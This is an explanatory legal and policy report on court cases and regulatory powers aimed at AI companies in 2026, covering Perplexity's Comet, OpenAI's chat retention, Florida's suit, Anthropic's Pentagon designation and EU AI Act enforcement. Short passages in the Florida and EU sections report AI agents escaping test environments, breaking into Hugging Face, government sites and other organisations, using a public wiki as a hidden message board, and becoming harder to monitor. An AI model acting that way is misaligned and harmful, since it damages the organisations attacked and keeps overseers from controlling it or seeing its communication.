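No court ruled on the order against Fable 5, and OpenAI did not contest the request to hold back GPT-5.6. In four other American disputes, plaintiffs asked a judge to change how an AI company operated or to undo a government decision about one. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, and The New York Times sued OpenAI. Those two were private lawsuits, so they are examples of what courts can do rather than of action by regulators. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on the state's behalf, and Anthropic sued the US government.

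### The test for a preliminary injunction

To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff has to persuade the judge of four things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 2008:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. Without an order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which a later payment of money could not put right.
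3. The harm to the plaintiff without an order outweighs the harm an order would do to the defendant.
4. An order would serve the public interest.

When the defendant is the government, judges consider the last two points together. State courts have their own versions of the test, and Florida's is similar.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant was logging into customers' Amazon accounts (Sheridan, Brooks et al., 2026). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both prohibit accessing a computer system without authorisation. The customers had authorised Comet to use their accounts, but Amazon had not.

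In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and granted a preliminary injunction, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's systems, and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained this way, but Comet itself would have stayed available.

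The judge gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court to intervene, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It is unclear whether the ban took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the injunction "had barred" Comet from Amazon's site, but Sheridan and colleagues say it "would have" done so.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Based on how the assistant works, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. As quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court described the assistant as taking screenshots on the user's computer and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses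 CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the hacking law.

Amazon was therefore unlikely to win, and its other arguments for an injunction also failed. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that the court saw no public interest in banning conduct that was probably lawful and did not think the possible harm to Amazon justified an order.

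The ruling may not protect every shopping agent. Some agents browse from their developer's servers, and a court could more easily find that those developers access the site themselves. The ruling also did not end Amazon's lawsuit.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It also covered data from businesses that connect their software to OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*.

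Both sides in a lawsuit must keep evidence that may be relevant, and a judge can order them to do so. This was such an order, not a preliminary injunction, so the news organisations did not have to show that they were likely to win. Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). For example, someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation.

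In a 2025 filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and overrode their choices. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that Wang declined to change the order, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein then rejected OpenAI's objections. He suggested that OpenAI's own user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

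The two sides negotiated the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025), which ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved, and new output from certain accounts. MLex notes that the duty to keep older data did not cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A conversation that someone in Chicago deleted in June 2025 could therefore remain in storage long after the general duty ended. In October, OpenAI said in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding that it keep a set of data from April to September.

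The New York order required OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted, but ChatGPT worked as before. Privacy regulators, by contrast, usually want companies to keep less data. For example, X's 2024 undertaking to the Irish High Court required it to delete data. The New York order also affected people around the world who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

### Florida's lawsuit and its request to halt new models

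Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state circuit court for Highlands County on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide.

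Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and an injunction.

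OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court. Florida's claims partly concerned a federal children's privacy law, because the state says ChatGPT collected data from children under 13 without checking their ages (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) explains that a state consumer claim does not become a federal case just because it alleges a breach of federal law.

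On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary one. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the motion asks the judge to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
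- stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The motion cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems or tried to. The targets included US government websites and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These incidents are serious, but they are hard to connect to a consumer lawsuit about what ChatGPT told its users and how OpenAI advertised it. The public nuisance claim may be the best link.

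Uthmeier also used OpenAI's own statements against it. Altman had spoken publicly about slowing AI development, and the motion says that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but weak, because a company can consistently support a limit on every developer and oppose one that applies only to itself.

OpenAI did not immediately comment on the motion, according to *Florida asks for emergency order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

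### Whether a Florida judge could stop development elsewhere

An injunction binds a company rather than a territory, so a Florida judge can sometimes order a company to do something in another state. But because OpenAI is based in California, a Florida court can normally hear only claims connected to what the company does in Florida. Offering ChatGPT to people in Florida clearly counts as activity there. Training a model in a data centre elsewhere, before anyone in Florida can use it, is much harder to connect to the state.

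The US Constitution also limits a state's power to regulate business beyond its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court interpreted that limit narrowly when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs. That law covered only pork sold in California, so by the same logic Florida might set conditions for models offered to its residents, but a ban on developing them anywhere would go much further.

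The judge would also have to write an order clear enough for OpenAI to follow. That would mean deciding who counts as independent and which guardrails are sufficient, both difficult technical questions for a county court. OpenAI could argue that a halt would do it irreparable harm because competitors would keep developing their models.

The request about minors is easier to confine to Florida, because OpenAI could introduce an age check for the state, as it did for Italy in 2023. The main obstacle would be constitutional protection of free speech. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Uthmeier's request for an injunction to keep children off Snapchat, finding that the state's social media law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). An appeals court later let Florida enforce that law during the litigation,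 so the Snapchat ruling is a poor guide to how a state judge would decide.

Florida's request to halt new models is broader than the Dutch order against Grok, which protected only people in the Netherlands. The restriction Florida wants would, by its own terms, apply outside the state.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic asked the courts to restrain the government. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a human making the decision. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept that term on 26 February.

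The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions, whereas most of the authorities in the other cases wanted an AI company to accept more of them.

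Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
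| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had not given the company a fair chance to respond, and had stretched the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The evidence included an email that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation became final, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would sabotage it.

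Lin held that losing constitutional rights is irreparable harm in itself. Anthropic had also presented undisputed evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Her ruling still allowed the department to stop buying Claude, provided it did so lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, weighed the harms very differently in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It weighed this against the harm of having judges manage how the military obtained AI technology during an active conflict. The two courts reached opposite results within two weeks because they applied different laws and because the Washington judges deferred more to the government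 on national security.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the department would need new versions. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI.

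Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggests hidden and hostile acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Other developers also shape their models through training, so on the majority's reading, the Pentagon could threaten any of them with the same designation if they refused its terms.

The two judgments can both stand. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so Anthropic won under one law and remained excluded under the other. MeriTalk reported in April that, under the first rulings, defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies could keep using it. The public's access to Claude did not change.

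It is less clear how completely the Pentagon stopped using Claude. On 6 March it ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a period that ended in early September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with the company. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

Anthropic has asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December, and the designation remains in force.

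## Powers to halt a general-purpose model that had not been used

The EU's AI Act, unlike most of the laws used in the earlier cases, has rules specifically for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to seek a model's removal from the EU market. By early December it had only sent questions to companies. It had also placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, but that tier's extra duties did not yet apply. Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, but these appear to give officials no power to stop a release.

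### What the AI Act allows

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The AI Act requires every provider of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has enforced these duties since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

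| Article | Power | What must come first | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | No earlier step | Requests from 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it | Consultation of the AI Board, where member states sit, and either too little information from Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate | None announced |
| 93 | Request compliance or extra safeguards, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For extra safeguards, an evaluation that raised serious concern | None announced |
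| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the company to reply | None announced |

The Commission may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before using Article 91, 92 or 93. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks under Article 93, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Italy's consumer authority settled its case against DeepSeek in a similar way.

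The European Commission's *Article 93* requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for extra safeguards, but not before it asks for a model's withdrawal. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for withdrawal, which is more drastic and must be "necessary and appropriate". Article 94 gives the company a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond.

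Article 93 uses the word "request", but a company that refuses can be fined under Article 101. A company that runs a model on its own servers could comply by blocking customers in the EU, much as OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023. A recall would not affect downloaded copies of a model such as DeepSeek's.

### The emergency power

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find that there appears, at first sight, to be an infringement. These rules took effect on 10 August.

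A company could challenge this emergency power by arguing that the Commission created it without authority from the legislators. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither those provisions nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a model's withdrawal and that the regulation only explains how to act in an emergency. No court appears to have considered the question.

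Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to test a model. Under the July regulation, the Commission can request access to the source code, the weights, the servers and everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. In the United States, early government access under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

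### What the 2026 amendments left alone

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as Buza and Giardini (2026) report in the May 2026 *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the amendments did not affect the powers over general-purpose models that began on 2 August. The wording of Articles 91 to 93 did not change.

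The enforcement powers do not start until August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land. This later date does not apply to Fable 5, GPT-5.6 or the other frontier models of 2026.

The Commission was still preparing separate procedural rules for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The Future of Life Institute commented on the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year deadline for a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The rules for models contain the same two limits.

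### The questions sent so far

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some requests concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

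The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies questions about these incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked for more detail, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

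In September the Commission came close to threatening to withdraw models. According to Cornelißen, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told OpenAI and Anthropic to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By then OpenAI had filed an incident report because its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

A Commission spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some reports, including *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), described the October questions as an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Such proceedings could lead to a fine, but the Commission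 can ask for a model's withdrawal without first opening them.

The Commission has used Article 91 but is not known to have used Articles 92 or 93. Neither article requires it to announce a request, so it may have begun an evaluation privately, but the withdrawal of a major model would be much more likely to be noticed.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which already applied to X's use of Grok. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list of designated services, according to CNA's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

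OpenAI has four months to comply with the additional duties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December, while Slaughter and May says January 2027. Like X, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it must do this for major new features before launching them, but it will not need the Commission's approval to launch. It will also have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

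Article 70 of the DSA lets the Commission order interim measures during a case if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The Commission has not announced a DSA case against ChatGPT, and it has not ordered interim measures in its case against X. As a last resort, and only if the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the Commission can ask the national regulator where the company is established to seek a temporary court order blocking access. For OpenAI, the request would go to Ireland's media regulator.

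The designation covers ChatGPT but not other companies' products that use OpenAI's models. A DSA order could therefore change what ChatGPT does in the EU while the same model stayed available through those products. The AI Act's powers apply to the model itself.

### Reports and fines in three US states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will apply from January 2027. Neither the California nor the New York law lets an official block or pause a release, and the Illinois law does not appear to either.

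California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and normally to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so a company that promised not to release a model without certain safeguards could be fined for releasing one without them. This gives the state some indirect influence over releases, but $1 million is very little for the developer of a popular frontier model, and the penalty comes after the release.

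New York's law is similar, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a comparable ban.

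Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If an auditor reported that a company's safeguards were inadequate, the report would embarrass the company and could support a lawsuit.

General consumer protection laws give states a stronger power, which Florida is using against OpenAI. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) explains that an injunction could make OpenAI change ChatGPT in Florida or stop offering some services there. Companies can challenge such restrictions in court, and federal law may override some state rules.

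### Why nobody had used the stronger powers

The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. By early December the Commission had held its AI Act powers for only four months, which easily explains why it had not fined anyone. It explains less well why the Commission had issued no emergency order, since Italy's Garante suspended ChatGPT ten days after the data breach and the US Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch. If the Commission only needed more time, it can be expected to open proceedings and reach findings during 2027 without any change in the law.

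The AI Office also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the Office was adding 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A small team can issue an order quickly, but it would struggle to evaluate several frontier models and then defend its conclusions in court. If staffing is the main obstacle, evaluations should become more frequent as new employees arrive.

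The Commission's legal case may also be too weak. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument might support a fine, but if the model had never been released, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw. A court ruling on the exemption would help settle this, as would the Commission's response to a similar incident involving a released model, because the exemption would then be a much weaker defence.

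Companies may also have complied before the Commission ordered anything. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". The most suggestive example is Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to the model before its powers began, and Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access after August if needed, according to the IAPP. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic may have expected a formal request, but the timing alone does not prove this. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had offered the Commission access to an earlier model before the powers began.

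The Commission has already used the DSA to get a product changed without issuing an interim order. In April 2024 it said it intended to suspend a rewards programme in TikTok Lite, a version of the video app, and TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later. To show something similar for a frontier model, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned, when the Commission objected and what the company then changed. Altman's public complaint about GPT-5.6 provided most of that information in the American case, but nobody has published an equivalent record for a model in the EU.

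Politics may also have played a part. McNeil notes that recent EU fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump and that the EU depends heavily on American software. If this made the Commission more cautious, one would expect it to treat a Chinese or European developer more severely for a comparable incident. There has not yet been a case to compare.

The Commission may have decided that withdrawal was the wrong remedy. Taking Claude or ChatGPT away from Europeans would not have made the companies' internal tests safer. Uuk reports that several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell disagree with a cautious approach. In an open letter, they urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also objected that the strictest duties rely on what companies say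 about themselves. An evaluation under Article 92 would let the Commission check some of those statements before deciding whether a restriction was justified.
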